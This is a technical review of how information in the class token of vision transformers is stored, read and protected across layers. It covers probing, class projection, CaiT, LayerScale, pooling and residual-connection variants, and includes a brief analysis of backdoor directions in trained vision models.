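If shuffling early class tokens doesn't change the answer, the model may not use their content, like the model with $y = p$ in the example. Or it may use the content but have enough copies in the patches to outweigh a wrong token, like the model with $y = x + 2p$. Both explanations fit the shuffling results and the experiment by Ghiasi and colleagues, in which a class token with no image content entered the last block and most answers were still correct.

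Measuring scores instead of accuracy would be a simple first step. If a wrong class token lowers the score of the correct class, the model uses the token's content even when the answer stays the same. Huang and Chang measured a score difference, but in the text they describe only where the answer changed.

An experiment could separate the two readings more clearly by weakening the copies in the patches and then swapping the class tokens. In the example, if $p$ is set to 0, the model with $y = p$ gives 0 whatever the class token holds, while the model with $y = x + 2p$ gives 1 with the cat's token and −1 with the dog's. In a real network, researchers could remove class information gradually by blending each image's patches with the average patches over many images. If the answer begins to follow the class token, later layers can use its content. However, the token might matter only when the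 patches are damaged, so the experiment would also need the scores from the undamaged network.

Parodi and Segado (2026), in *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, show that testing one token at a time can miss much of the tokens' combined effect. They set the four register tokens to zero in DINOv2 with registers and in DINOv3. In DINOv2, the drops in classification accuracy from zeroing each register separately added up to 5.2 percentage points, while zeroing all four together lowered accuracy by 18.9 points. In DINOv3, the figures were 7.0 and 36.6. They say they zeroed the outputs of the final layer, but the zeroing must have happened before the last attention step, because otherwise it could not have affected the class token.

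When Parodi and Segado replaced each register with its average over 5,000 images, accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. The model needed something in those positions for attention to work normally, but that content didn't have to be specific to the image. The losses above therefore don't mean that the registers held copies of the same image information.

### A planted signal that survives from the middle layers

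Content added to the class token in the middle layers can affect the output. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied ViT-B/16 models deliberately trained to give one fixed answer whenever an image contains a planted pattern. Because the researchers knew the pattern, they could follow its signal through the network. At each layer $\ell$, they averaged the difference between the class tokens of $n$ images with the pattern, $\tilde{c}_\ell$, and without it, $c_\ell$:

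$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{images}} (\tilde{c}_\ell - c_\ell)$$

They then added $r_\ell$ to the class token of ordinary images at the same layer. This generally had little effect in the early layers, but the share of images that received the fixed answer then rose sharply within two or three layers. The layer where the rise began depended on the kind of pattern. For one kind, it was layer 5 or 6 on all three image datasets.

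The effect may be weak in early layers because the class token has not yet collected anything about the pattern, so $r_\ell$ contains little to add. The weak effect is therefore not evidence that later updates erase the signal. After the rise, the added signal survives all the remaining blocks and overrides the evidence for the image's true class. In the counting model, by contrast, a copied class token changed the answer only in the final layers. One possible reason is that these models learned to let the planted pattern override everything else, which a normal class signal doesn't do.

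Karayalçin and colleagues estimated a new direction at every layer, so the steering results can't show whether the signal stays along the same direction. In a second test that comes closer to showing this, they took the direction from one layer and removed it from all the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. On average, the share of images with the pattern that got the fixed answer fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The direction from a single layer therefore matters in much of the network, but this test changes the patch tokens as well as the class token.

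The patches also seem to carry part of the signal. Adding the direction to the class token alone at one chosen layer gave the fixed answer for 67.6% of images on average, compared with 93.7% for adding the corresponding directions to all tokens.

### Does the last MLP depend on early class tokens?

Chatzoudis and colleagues offer a different argument against the view that early content goes unused. They built an approximate version of the MLPs in CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. At each layer $i$, the approximation turns the MLP's input into a list of features $z_i$, of which only a few are active for any token. It then rebuilds the MLP update at layer $\ell$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

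$$\hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{i \le \ell} D_{i \to \ell}\, z_i$$

The matrices $D_{i \to \ell}$ are learned. Each layer's share of the credit is the dot product of its term with the sum, divided by the sum's squared length, so the shares add up to one.

For patches, most of the credit went to the layer whose update was being approximated. For the class token, credit for the last MLP's update was spread across many layers, and several early layers had shares at least as large as the last layer's. The researchers conclude that the final class token combines information from many layers. They also tested the shares by removing terms from the rebuilt last update. In ViT-B/32, removing the term for each image's highest-scoring layer reduced accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 80.5% to 74.9%. Keeping only the terms for the four highest-scoring layers left accuracy at about 80.5%.

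The approximation matches the model's behaviour well. When it replaced all twelve MLP updates to the class token in ViT-B/16, accuracy was between 83.3% and 84.5%, depending on how the researchers enforced sparsity, compared with 84.3% normally. Replacing the updates to every token reduced accuracy to between 70.8% and 83.1%. The class token result may partly reflect how little CLIP depends on these updates, since replacing them with their average over images lowers ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

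The spread of credit is weaker evidence that the model uses early content. The approximation learns to predict the last update from early features, which can work because both depend on the same image, but the real MLP takes only the current class token as input. A constant part of the update could also produce the spread. Gandelsman and colleagues found that the direct contributions of CLIP's MLPs are close to constant across images, and the approximation can rebuild a constant vector from always-active features at any layer. Removing that vector would still reduce accuracy, because the vector shifts the scores of some classes more than others. Subtracting the average update before calculating the shares would show how much of the early credit depends on the image.

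### Probes and class projection, layer by layer

Label information reaches the class token at different depths in different models. The lab note describes a gradual rise, while Parodi and Segado found an abrupt one in small versions of DINOv2 with registers and DINOv3. Up to layer 8, probes on any token scored below 6% in DINOv2 and below 14% in DINOv3. By the last layer, probes on the class token reached 67.3% in DINOv2 and 61.9% in DINOv3. Information can also become harder to read in later layers. In DINOv3, probe accuracy for one register fell from 10.7% at layer 10 to 3.0% at layer 11.

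In CLIP ViT-L/14, probes predict the label better from the patches than from the class token for much of the network. But the patch probes in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* read the average of all ordinary patches, and averaging can cancel noise that remains in a single token, so each patch need not hold more label information than the class token. The paper also reports that replacing the few patches that attract most of the attention with nearby ordinary ones in the final layers improved image search. The correct image came first for 37.5% of captions from the COCO dataset, up from 35.3%. What the class token reads in the final layers therefore affects how well CLIP matches images to captions.

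Class projection often finds less label information than a newly trained probe. In the lab note's ViT-B/16, the model's own classifier did much worse on intermediate class tokens than probes trained for each layer, which suggests that the label information changes form with depth. At layer 5, the classifier was right for only about 10% of images, but the rank-based score that Vilas and colleagues use was about 0.95, so the token already held information that the final classifier could use to rule out most classes.

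Vilas and colleagues argue that class projection is better than probing for finding information that the model uses. They trained a separate probe for every layer and token position in ViT-B/32, with ten examples per class. In some layers the probes were more accurate than class projection. But when the researchers removed image patches in order of probe score, the order did not significantly predict which patches mattered for the model's answer.

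For comparison, they ranked patches with a method based on class projection. With $E$ for the model's classifier matrix, $c_\ell$ for the class token after block $\ell$ and $t$ for the correct class, the importance of patch $j$ is

$$I_j = -\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha_{0j}}\, \mathrm{CE}(E c_\ell,\, t)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the correct class has a high probability. A patch is important if giving it more of the class token's attention would lower this loss. The researchers added up the scores over blocks and heads. With this ranking, they could remove up to 60% of the patches, starting with the least important, without reducing accuracy.

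This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class projection. The probe score measures what a patch contains, while $I_j$ measures how attention to the patch would affect the class token. If the class token already gets a patch's label information elsewhere, removing the patch may do little harm, even if it contains a lot of that information. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers could calculate the same derivative with a trained probe in place of $E$, or rank patches by their own class projection scores.

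Class projection can also find information that does not determine the model's answer. In ViT-B/32, 95.6% of images had at least one patch in the last block that ranked the correct class first, but the model classified only 81.7% of images correctly. Many misclassified images therefore had a patch that matched the correct class. Some of these matches may be due to chance because each image has many patches, and the class token has no signal identifying which patch is right.

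Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, used class projection to follow the class token before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ordinary blur and noise, not on specially designed attacks as the title might suggest. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. The probability of the correct class was similar in the early layers of all the models, but in the middle to late layers it was higher in the models trained on the strongest blur or noise. Among images for which a model ranked the correct class first at some layer, the fine-tuned models did so at an earlier layer, especially for blur.

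The class token may have gathered the relevant information earlier, or it may have held the same information in a form closer to the form the classifier uses. Training new probes at each layer, before and after fine-tuning, would distinguish these explanations. If the probes improved as well, more information would have become linearly readable, but if only class projection improved, the information would mainly have changed form.

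The final class token may not contain everything useful in earlier ones. *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers* (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues) cites a result from DINOv2 in which a classifier that reads the class tokens of the last four layers together outperforms probes on a single layer. The earlier tokens may hold information that the last one has lost, or they may hold the same information in a form that is easier to read. The larger input also gives the classifier more weights to fit, which may contribute to the improvement.

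### Artistic style hidden in late class tokens

A signal can seem lost because something else dominates the measurement. Researchers at the University of Toronto tested this with artistic style in *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*. They combined 1,000 photographs of objects with 1,000 paintings, using software that redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. Every object therefore appears in many styles, and every style is applied to many objects.

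They then took class tokens from five frozen ViT-B/16 models: CLIP, BEiT-3, DINOv3, MAE and one trained on labels. For each image, they found the other image with the most similar class token. In late layers, this nearest neighbour had the same style less than 1% of the time. They then trained a linear map from the token's 768 dimensions to 256 to bring images of the same style together. With this map, the nearest neighbour had the same style about 88% of the time. *Zero-shot style transfer and content/style probing*, a fuller account of the project, explains that the test images used photographs or styles left out of training, so the map had not just memorised them.

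A small calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose each token is the sum of an object part of length 3 and a style part of length 1, perpendicular to each other, and that different objects and different styles also have perpendicular parts. Two images of the same object in different styles then have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.9$$

Two images of different objects in the same style have a similarity of only 0.1, so an image's nearest neighbour will show the same object even though the style part is intact. A linear map that removes the object part raises the similarity between images of the same style to 1.

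The trained maps did not separate style from content completely. As the maps gained dimensions and used deeper layers, a larger share of their mistakes were images from the same object category in the wrong style. That share can rise even while the total number of mistakes falls.

Low similarity scores therefore don't show that information is missing. The Toronto researchers also used raw similarity to search for line drawings of the same kind of scene, which worked 97.9% of the time with DINOv3 and 25.5% with MAE. Without a probe, we can't tell whether MAE's class token lacks the category or holds it in a form that cosine similarity misses.

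The style probes can't show how style information reached the late layers. The class token may have carried it forward from an early block, or attention may have written it again from the patches. The probes also can't show whether the models use style for anything. One could test this by removing the directions that the style map reads and measuring the effect on object classification, provided that the removal leaves object information intact.

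## Designs that protect, delay or remove the class token

In a standard ViT, the class token enters before the first block, passes through the same weights as the patches, and has every update simply added to it. Researchers have trained models that change each of these choices. Most wanted higher accuracy or better patch features, but their results also show which parts of the class token's path are necessary.

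### Adding the token in the last blocks

Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, argue that a ViT asks the same weights to do two conflicting jobs, guiding attention between patches and summarising the image for the classifier. Their architecture, CaiT, separates the two. Its first stage is an ordinary ViT with no class token. In the second stage, usually two blocks long, a learned class token $c$ reads the finished patches. For one attention head, each of these blocks computes

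$$c' = c + W_O \sum_{j=0}^{N} \alpha_{0j}\, W_V \hat{z}_j, \qquad c'' = c' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(c'))$$

where $\hat{z}_0$ is the normalised class token and $\hat{z}_1, \dots, \hat{z}_N$ are the normalised patches. The patches don't change in this stage, so nothing can leak into them from the class token. The stage is also cheap, because the model computes attention for one token instead of for all of them.

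To find the best place to insert the token, Touvron and colleagues trained versions of DeiT-S on ImageNet.

| Design | Blocks before the token enters | Blocks after | Accuracy | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class token | 0 | 12 | 79.9 | 4.6 |
| Average of patches, no token | – | – | 80.3 | 4.6 |
| Late token, patches still change | 2, 4 or 8 | 10, 8 or 4 | 80.0 | 4.6 |
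| Late token, patches still change | 10 | 2 | 80.5 | 4.6 |
| Late token, patches still change | 11 | 1 | 80.3 | 4.6 |
| Late token, patches frozen | 9 | 3 | 79.6 | 3.6 |
| Late token, patches frozen | 10 | 2 | 80.3 | 4.0 |
| Late token, patches frozen | 11 | 1 | 80.6 | 4.3 |
| Late token, patches frozen | 12 | 1 | 80.8 | 4.7 |
| Late token, patches frozen | 12 | 2 | 80.8 | 4.7 |

Accuracy was 80.0% whether the class token entered after two, four or eight blocks. This doesn't fit the suggestion that a late token helps because it disturbs attention between the patches in fewer blocks. If that were the reason, accuracy should rise steadily as the token enters later.

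Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. Two models insert the token after 11 blocks. One updates its patches in the last block and the other freezes them, but patch updates in the last block can't affect the prediction. The two models therefore compute the same kind of function, yet their accuracies differ by 0.3 points, so a gap of that size may come from randomness in training. In a 36-block model, adding the class-attention stage raised accuracy by even less, from 83.0% to 83.2%. The best frozen-patch models beat the ordinary class token by 0.9 points, but they have one or two extra blocks, and the larger has 26 million parameters instead of 22 million.

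It is safer to conclude that an image classifier can do without a class token for its first ten blocks. When Ghiasi and colleagues kept image content out of the token until the last block of a trained ViT, accuracy fell by 5.6 points. A model trained with a class token added only in the late blocks loses no accuracy, so most of that drop probably reflects how that network learned to use its patches or token, not a need to store image content in the token early.

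The result may not hold for other kinds of training. Marouani and colleagues trained a CaiT version of DINOv2 ViT-L, which scored 84.0% on ImageNet and 43.5 on the segmentation dataset ADE20K, compared with 85.3% and 45.7 for the ordinary design. When both designs had extra learned keys and values in attention, the gaps shrank to 0.2 and 0.9 points, and CaiT did slightly better at object detection. One possible explanation is that the early class token in DINOv2 partly acts as a register, so removing it hurts less when tokens can attend to the extra keys instead. These results are also relevant to Lappe and Giese's proposal to drop the class token from hidden layers, because they studied DINOv2.

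### LayerScale

CaiT also includes LayerScale, which multiplies each entry of an update by its own learned weight before adding it to the stream:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D)\,\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The MLP step has its own set of weights. All of them start at the same small value, which is 0.1 for models of up to 18 blocks, $10^{-5}$ for 24 blocks and $10^{-6}$ for deeper ones. Each block therefore passes its tokens on almost unchanged at the start of training, with a gain close to 1 along every direction.

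LayerScale, which multiplies each dimension of an update by a learned weight, made deeper models easier to train. It raised the accuracy of DeiT-S from 79.9% to 80.5% with 12 blocks and from 81.9% to 82.9% with 36. Using a single learned weight per update instead gave 81.6% with 36 blocks. LayerScale adds only a few thousand parameters, which can be merged into the output matrices after training, so it doesn't enlarge the set of functions the network can compute.

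In a follow-up experiment, Touvron and colleagues took the final weights from a trained model and kept them fixed while training a new one. Accuracy hardly changed with 12 or 18 blocks, but with 36 blocks it was 81.6%, compared with 82.9% when the weights could grow during training. Much of the benefit for deep models therefore comes from how the weights change during training.

LayerScale keeps updates in late blocks small at the start of training, but it does not necessarily protect a stored signal in the finished model. In a trained 36-block model with LayerScale, updates were on average 20% as long as the stream, a ratio $R$ of about 5. Without LayerScale, the relative length of the updates varied more between blocks and was lower in some of the deepest ones.

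### Separate weights for the class token and the patches

Marouani and colleagues kept the class token in every block but gave it some weights of its own, while the class token and patches still attended to each other. They first separated only the normalisation layers, including LayerScale, because LayerNorm already separates the class token from the patches in ordinary models. They then separated other layers in the first third of the network as well. The table gives results for DINOv2 ViT-L with extra learned keys and values. The segmentation score is the average overlap with the correct regions on three datasets, and depth error is the average error in metres when a linear probe estimates distances.

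| Separate weights | Extra parameters | Segmentation | Depth error | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.5 | 1.232 | 85.4 |
| Normalisation in all blocks | 0.05% | 65.6 | 1.178 | 85.1 |
| Also early queries, keys and values | 8% | 66.6 | 1.165 | 85.2 |
| Also early MLPs, but shared queries, keys and values | 22% | 65.2 | 1.189 | 85.1 |
| Also all other early layers | 33% | 66.1 | 1.174 | 85.3 |

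The best version uses 8% more memory for weights but no more operations per image, because each token still passes through one set of weights. Parameter count alone can't explain its gains, since the version with 33% more parameters did worse on segmentation.

Separating every layer in the first half of the network gave a segmentation score of 65.7. Doing so in the second half gave 64.5, below the 65.6 from separate normalisation alone. Separate weights in late blocks seem to undo the benefit of separate normalisation, though each figure comes from one model.

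Using separate query, key and value projections for the class token and patches in the early blocks, with shared normalisation, gave about the same results as the ordinary model. This is surprising because a linear projection with a bias can absorb LayerNorm's learned weights, so separate projections can imitate separate LayerNorm weights before attention in the same block. The benefit of separate normalisation must therefore come from the later blocks, the LayerNorm before the MLP, LayerScale, or easier training. Separating these one at a time would show which.

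DINOv2 models with registers also improved, by 1.9 points on ADE20K, and models with neither registers nor extra keys and values improved by 1.6. The gains were small for ViT-B, and the results were mixed for ViT-H. In DeiT-III, which learns from labels, ViT-B improved at segmentation but ViT-L did not. Marouani and colleagues suggest that the larger model's patch features get worse during training because no loss acts on the patches directly.

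In almost all of these models, ImageNet accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. Separate weights helped the patches represent their own locations but didn't add usable class information to the final summary. Any damage that sharing weights with the patches does to the class token's content is too small to affect ImageNet accuracy.

### Pooling the patches instead

A model can also do without a class token at every depth. Average pooling takes the mean of the final patch tokens. Attention pooling takes a weighted mean, with weights that depend on a learned query $q$:

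$$y_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j, \qquad y_{\text{att}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot W_K p_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) W_V\, p_j$$

Attention pooling resembles a CaiT class-attention block whose token has not passed through any earlier layers. In both attention pooling and average pooling, the patches' residual connections carry image content from the first layer to the last, whereas a class token has to collect that content along the way. But average pooling dilutes evidence from a single location. If one patch out of 196 has a signal of 5 and the rest have none, the average is only about 0.026. Attention pooling can give that patch more weight.

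In controlled comparisons, the choice between a class token and pooling usually makes little difference to image classification accuracy. The learning-rate comparison by Dosovitskiy and colleagues is one example. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) also compared the class token, average pooling and attention pooling, and found similar accuracy for all three.

That paper dropped the token to save memory. The hardware padded the number of tokens to a multiple of 128, so 256 patches fit exactly, but one extra token increased the padded length to 384.

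Other comparisons slightly favour average pooling, usually for a reason specific to the model. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) trained DeiT in three sizes with an attention mask that gives more weight to nearby patches. With this mask, average pooling often worked slightly better than a class token, but the mask improved results with both. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) cites a gain from average pooling in another model, CPVT, and links it to the average not depending on where in the image the evidence lies.

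The largest gap is in *BinaryViT* (2023), which uses binary values to save computation. Replacing its class token with average pooling raised ImageNet accuracy from 48.5% to 56.4%. Unlike an ordinary class token, a single binary token can represent very little, and averaging 196 of them gives the classifier much finer values.

The best pooling method also depends on the task and the amount of training data. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), average pooling was the best fixed method for segmentation, filling in missing parts of images and classifying scenes. Attention pooling often did worse, except on larger datasets such as ImageNet-100, where it had enough labels to learn which patches to weight most.

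Leading encoders use different designs. DINOv3 (2025) keeps a class token and adds registers, while SigLIP 2 (2025) has neither. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) note in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that AIMv2, which learns to predict an image piece by piece, also has no class token. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) lists the original SigLIP and CoCa, another image–text model, among the models that use attention to pool or combine features.

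### Reading the token before the last layer

If late updates damage useful content in the class token, a classifier can use the token from an earlier layer. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer by layer, module by module* with an 86-million-parameter ViT trained on ImageNet-21k. They froze the model and trained linear probes on its class token at every layer, using 11 datasets that included flowers, sketches and images with added noise.

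On easy datasets such as Flowers102, the last layers were among the most accurate. On datasets that differed more from the training images, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on each dataset, the last layer was always best. They conclude that distribution shift, a difference between the training images and the new ones, causes the decline in the last layers.

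The experiment supports this only in part. The researchers had no direct measure of shift, so they ranked the datasets by the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which also depends on how hard each task is. Fine-tuning also trains the last layer to separate the new classes, so it should improve that layer regardless of what caused the earlier decline. The decline does show that late updates can make some information in the class token harder to read. Dilution alone can't explain the decline, because each layer had its own probe.

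The probes also read the token at different points within each block. The table gives the best accuracy over all layers for three of these points.

| Dataset | Block output | MLP hidden units | MLP update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 96.62 | 91.64 | 95.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.07 | 85.30 | 89.98 |
| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 59.80 | 63.35 | 58.00 |
| Sketches | 32.99 | 34.90 | 28.45 |

The hidden units did best on the harder datasets. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that having 3,072 dimensions instead of 768 makes different features easier to separate. But the MLP update is a linear function of the hidden units, so any linear probe on the update has an exact equivalent on the hidden units. The hidden units' lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 must therefore reflect how well the probes trained or generalised, rather than a lack of information. The same may be true of some of the other differences.

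The later study by Odonnat and colleagues covered 15 vision models and 18 datasets, but it averaged the patches and left out the class token. Choosing the best layer and point within it raised average accuracy by 4.4 points in a large ViT trained on labels, 2.4 in DINOv2 and 1.7 in DINOv3. These gains are upper limits because the researchers used the test results to choose the best location. Always using the hidden units of the last MLP beat the final block output in 63.7% of cases and captured 41.9% of the possible gain.

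Gains were larger on datasets where the probes made more errors. With corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gains grew as the corruption became stronger, and the best layer moved earlier. This is better evidence about shift than the ranking of datasets in the first study, because only the image quality changes. However, this evidence concerns patch averages, and the models differ in many ways besides their training data.

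A classifier that reads the class token from only one earlier layer misses whatever later blocks add. Some DINOv2 classifiers avoid this by reading class tokens from several layers together. If blocks 9 to 12 erase a signal that was present in $c_8$, a classifier that also reads $c_8$ can still use it. This makes the classifier larger, with more weights to fit. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) combined layers to detect images unlike the training data and found that a moderate number usually helped, but combining more could make detection worse. For most models, the best single layer was near the end.

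Very early class tokens may also contain little useful information. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) compared readouts from frozen models on a dataset of 200 bird species. At layer 3 of DINOv2, a probe on the class token reached 6.87%, while a trained readout that selects and combines patches reached 33.62%. The patch readout is more flexible than a linear probe, so the gap partly reflects the method. Still, an early class token holds only the image information that attention has already written into it, so a classifier that needs early detail may do better reading the patches.

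### Weakening the shortcut

Other designs change how old content travels through the network. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, argue that shortcuts inject an "echo" of shallow features into deep layers, which leaves the network less room for abstract ones. They multiplied each shortcut by a factor that falls steadily with depth:

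$$x_{\ell+1} = \alpha_\ell\, x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad \alpha_\ell = 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha_{\min})\,\ell}{L}$$

With $\alpha_{\min} = 0.6$ and one factor for each of 12 blocks, the shortcuts alone carry 4.7% of the starting content to the end of the network. If each block applies its factor in both the attention and MLP steps, this falls to 0.2%. Content added in late blocks shrinks much less. The change adds no learned parameters, but it made training less stable, so the researchers initialized the output layer of every update to zero.

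They tested the design in an MAE with a ViT-B/16 encoder. They also added direct connections from the encoder to the decoder, so the decoder could still get the fine detail it needs to reconstruct pixels. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for three ways of using the encoder. The nearest-neighbour method gives each image the label of the most similar training images.

| Model | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
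|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAE | 27.4 | 67.8 | 83.6 |
| Weakened shortcuts | 63.9 | 72.7 | 82.9 |

Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose by 36.5 points, but linear-probe accuracy rose by only 4.9. The ordinary MAE must therefore have already contained much of the class information, but other content dominated the similarity between images, as in the example of objects and artistic styles. Weakening the shortcuts seems to have reduced that other content more than it added class information. The ordinary model was slightly better after fine-tuning, which suggests that the other content was either useful or easy to suppress once labels were available.

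The encoder–decoder connections could also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues tested them with and without weakened shortcuts in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and found that most of the gain there came from weakening the shortcuts. After 400,000 training steps, FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better), was 17.2 for the ordinary model, 16.5 with only the added connections and 11.8 with both changes.

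These results seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues, who found that weaker shortcuts made convolutional networks much less accurate. But He and colleagues halved all 54 shortcuts, which left almost nothing of the early signal, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the early shortcuts almost intact. Zhang and colleagues also trained their networks to reconstruct or generate images, which rewards fine detail more than classification does.

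The argument about echoes applies most directly to the patches, whose shortcuts start with detailed local content. The class token's shortcut starts with the same vector for every image, so the only image information it can carry forward is what attention has already selected. Weakening this shortcut might remove useful summaries without removing much pixel detail. Giving the patches and the class token different shortcut weights could test this.

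### Keeping updates perpendicular to the stream

*Revisiting Residual Connections* leaves the shortcut alone and changes the update. It removes the part of each update that points along the token's current direction:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + F(x_n) - \frac{x_n \cdot F(x_n)}{\lVert x_n \rVert^2}\, x_n$$

The update is orthogonal to the old token, so the new token keeps the same component along the old one and, by the Pythagorean theorem, can't be shorter. The update therefore can't shrink all the stored content at once.

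The design can still lose an individual signal, because an update perpendicular to the token can remove content along one direction while adding it along another. Each perpendicular update also lengthens the token vector, so old content can become a smaller share of it.

In ViTs that classify from the class token, the change raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.1% to 75.5% for ViT-B and from 67.4% to 70.2% for a six-block ViT-S. Convolutional networks improved much less. The change adds little computation, about six operations per number in each token per update. But the ViT-B baseline is weak, since DeiT-B reaches 81.8% on the same dataset with a different training recipe. The gain could shrink in a better-trained model, and accuracy alone can't show that the class token kept more of its early content.

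### Several streams and direct links across depth

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream of each token with $n$ parallel ones. If $X_\ell$ is a table with one stream per row, each step computes

$$X_{\ell+1} = H_{\text{res}} X_\ell + H_{\text{post}}^\top F(H_{\text{pre}} X_\ell)$$

$H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input, $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the update among them, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams' old contents. So a model could keep a signal in one stream while writing mainly to another.

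*Hyper-Connections* (2024) tested two versions with two streams on ImageNet. Its ordinary ViT-B/16 reached 76.38% accuracy, and the paper reports relative gains of 1.22% and 0.88% for the two versions. The gains shrank as training went on, which the paper attributes to repeated passes over the same images. Two streams double the size of the state each token carries between blocks.

Unrestricted mixing can amplify or shrink old content over many layers. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, restrict $H_{\text{res}}$ to prevent this. As *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) explains, the entries of $H_{\text{res}}$ can't be negative, and every row and column must sum to one. The column condition keeps a signal's total over all streams constant, but mixing can still spread the signal between them. If one stream holds 4 and another holds 0, equal mixing leaves 2 in each, so the original values are no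 longer stored separately. Xie and colleagues report better performance and stable training at large scale, but their evidence comes from language models.

*Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) uses the same restriction in a ViT-B with eight streams. But in its printed formula, every layer starts with eight identical copies of the token and sums the streams at the end. Under the column condition, $H_{\text{res}}$ then has no effect on the result, so this version can't test whether separate streams protect a signal.

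Attention residuals go further and keep every earlier update separately. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that in an ordinary stream, a late layer can't choose to read the output of layer 3 alone, because later updates have been added to it. With attention residuals, the input to step $\ell$ is instead a weighted average of the starting vector $v_0$ and all earlier updates $v_1, \dots, v_{\ell-1}$:

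$$x_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \pi_i v_i, \qquad \pi_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(w_\ell \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_i)\big)$$

Here $w_\ell$ is a learned query for that step. According to *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), it starts at zero, so all the weights are equal at first. The average then points in the same direction as the ordinary sum, and LayerNorm removes the difference in length.

Suppose one update writes $5u$ and a later one writes $-5u$. The two cancel in the ordinary sum. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average contains $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 5 = 4$ along $u$, so a later step can recover a signal that the ordinary sum would lose. This takes more memory, because a 12-block model must keep up to 25 vectors for each token instead of one.

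Few vision experiments have used this design, and they don't measure the class token. *NavOne* (2026) uses attention residuals in a 12-layer ViT that plans routes on maps, and lets each map position weight the earlier layers differently. *Rethinking Cross-Layer Information Routing in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applied the original design to an image generator and achieved a best FID of 8.71. A version that also accounted for the denoising stage lowered the FID to 7.56 with fewer training steps. The best way to combine layers may therefore depend on the task.

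*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) removed groups of earlier outputs from a model with attention residuals and found that the average of their weights $\pi_i$ was a poor guide to how much the model depended on those outputs. A class token with access to all its earlier updates would need the same kind of test, because a high weight on an early update would not prove that the final answer depends on it.
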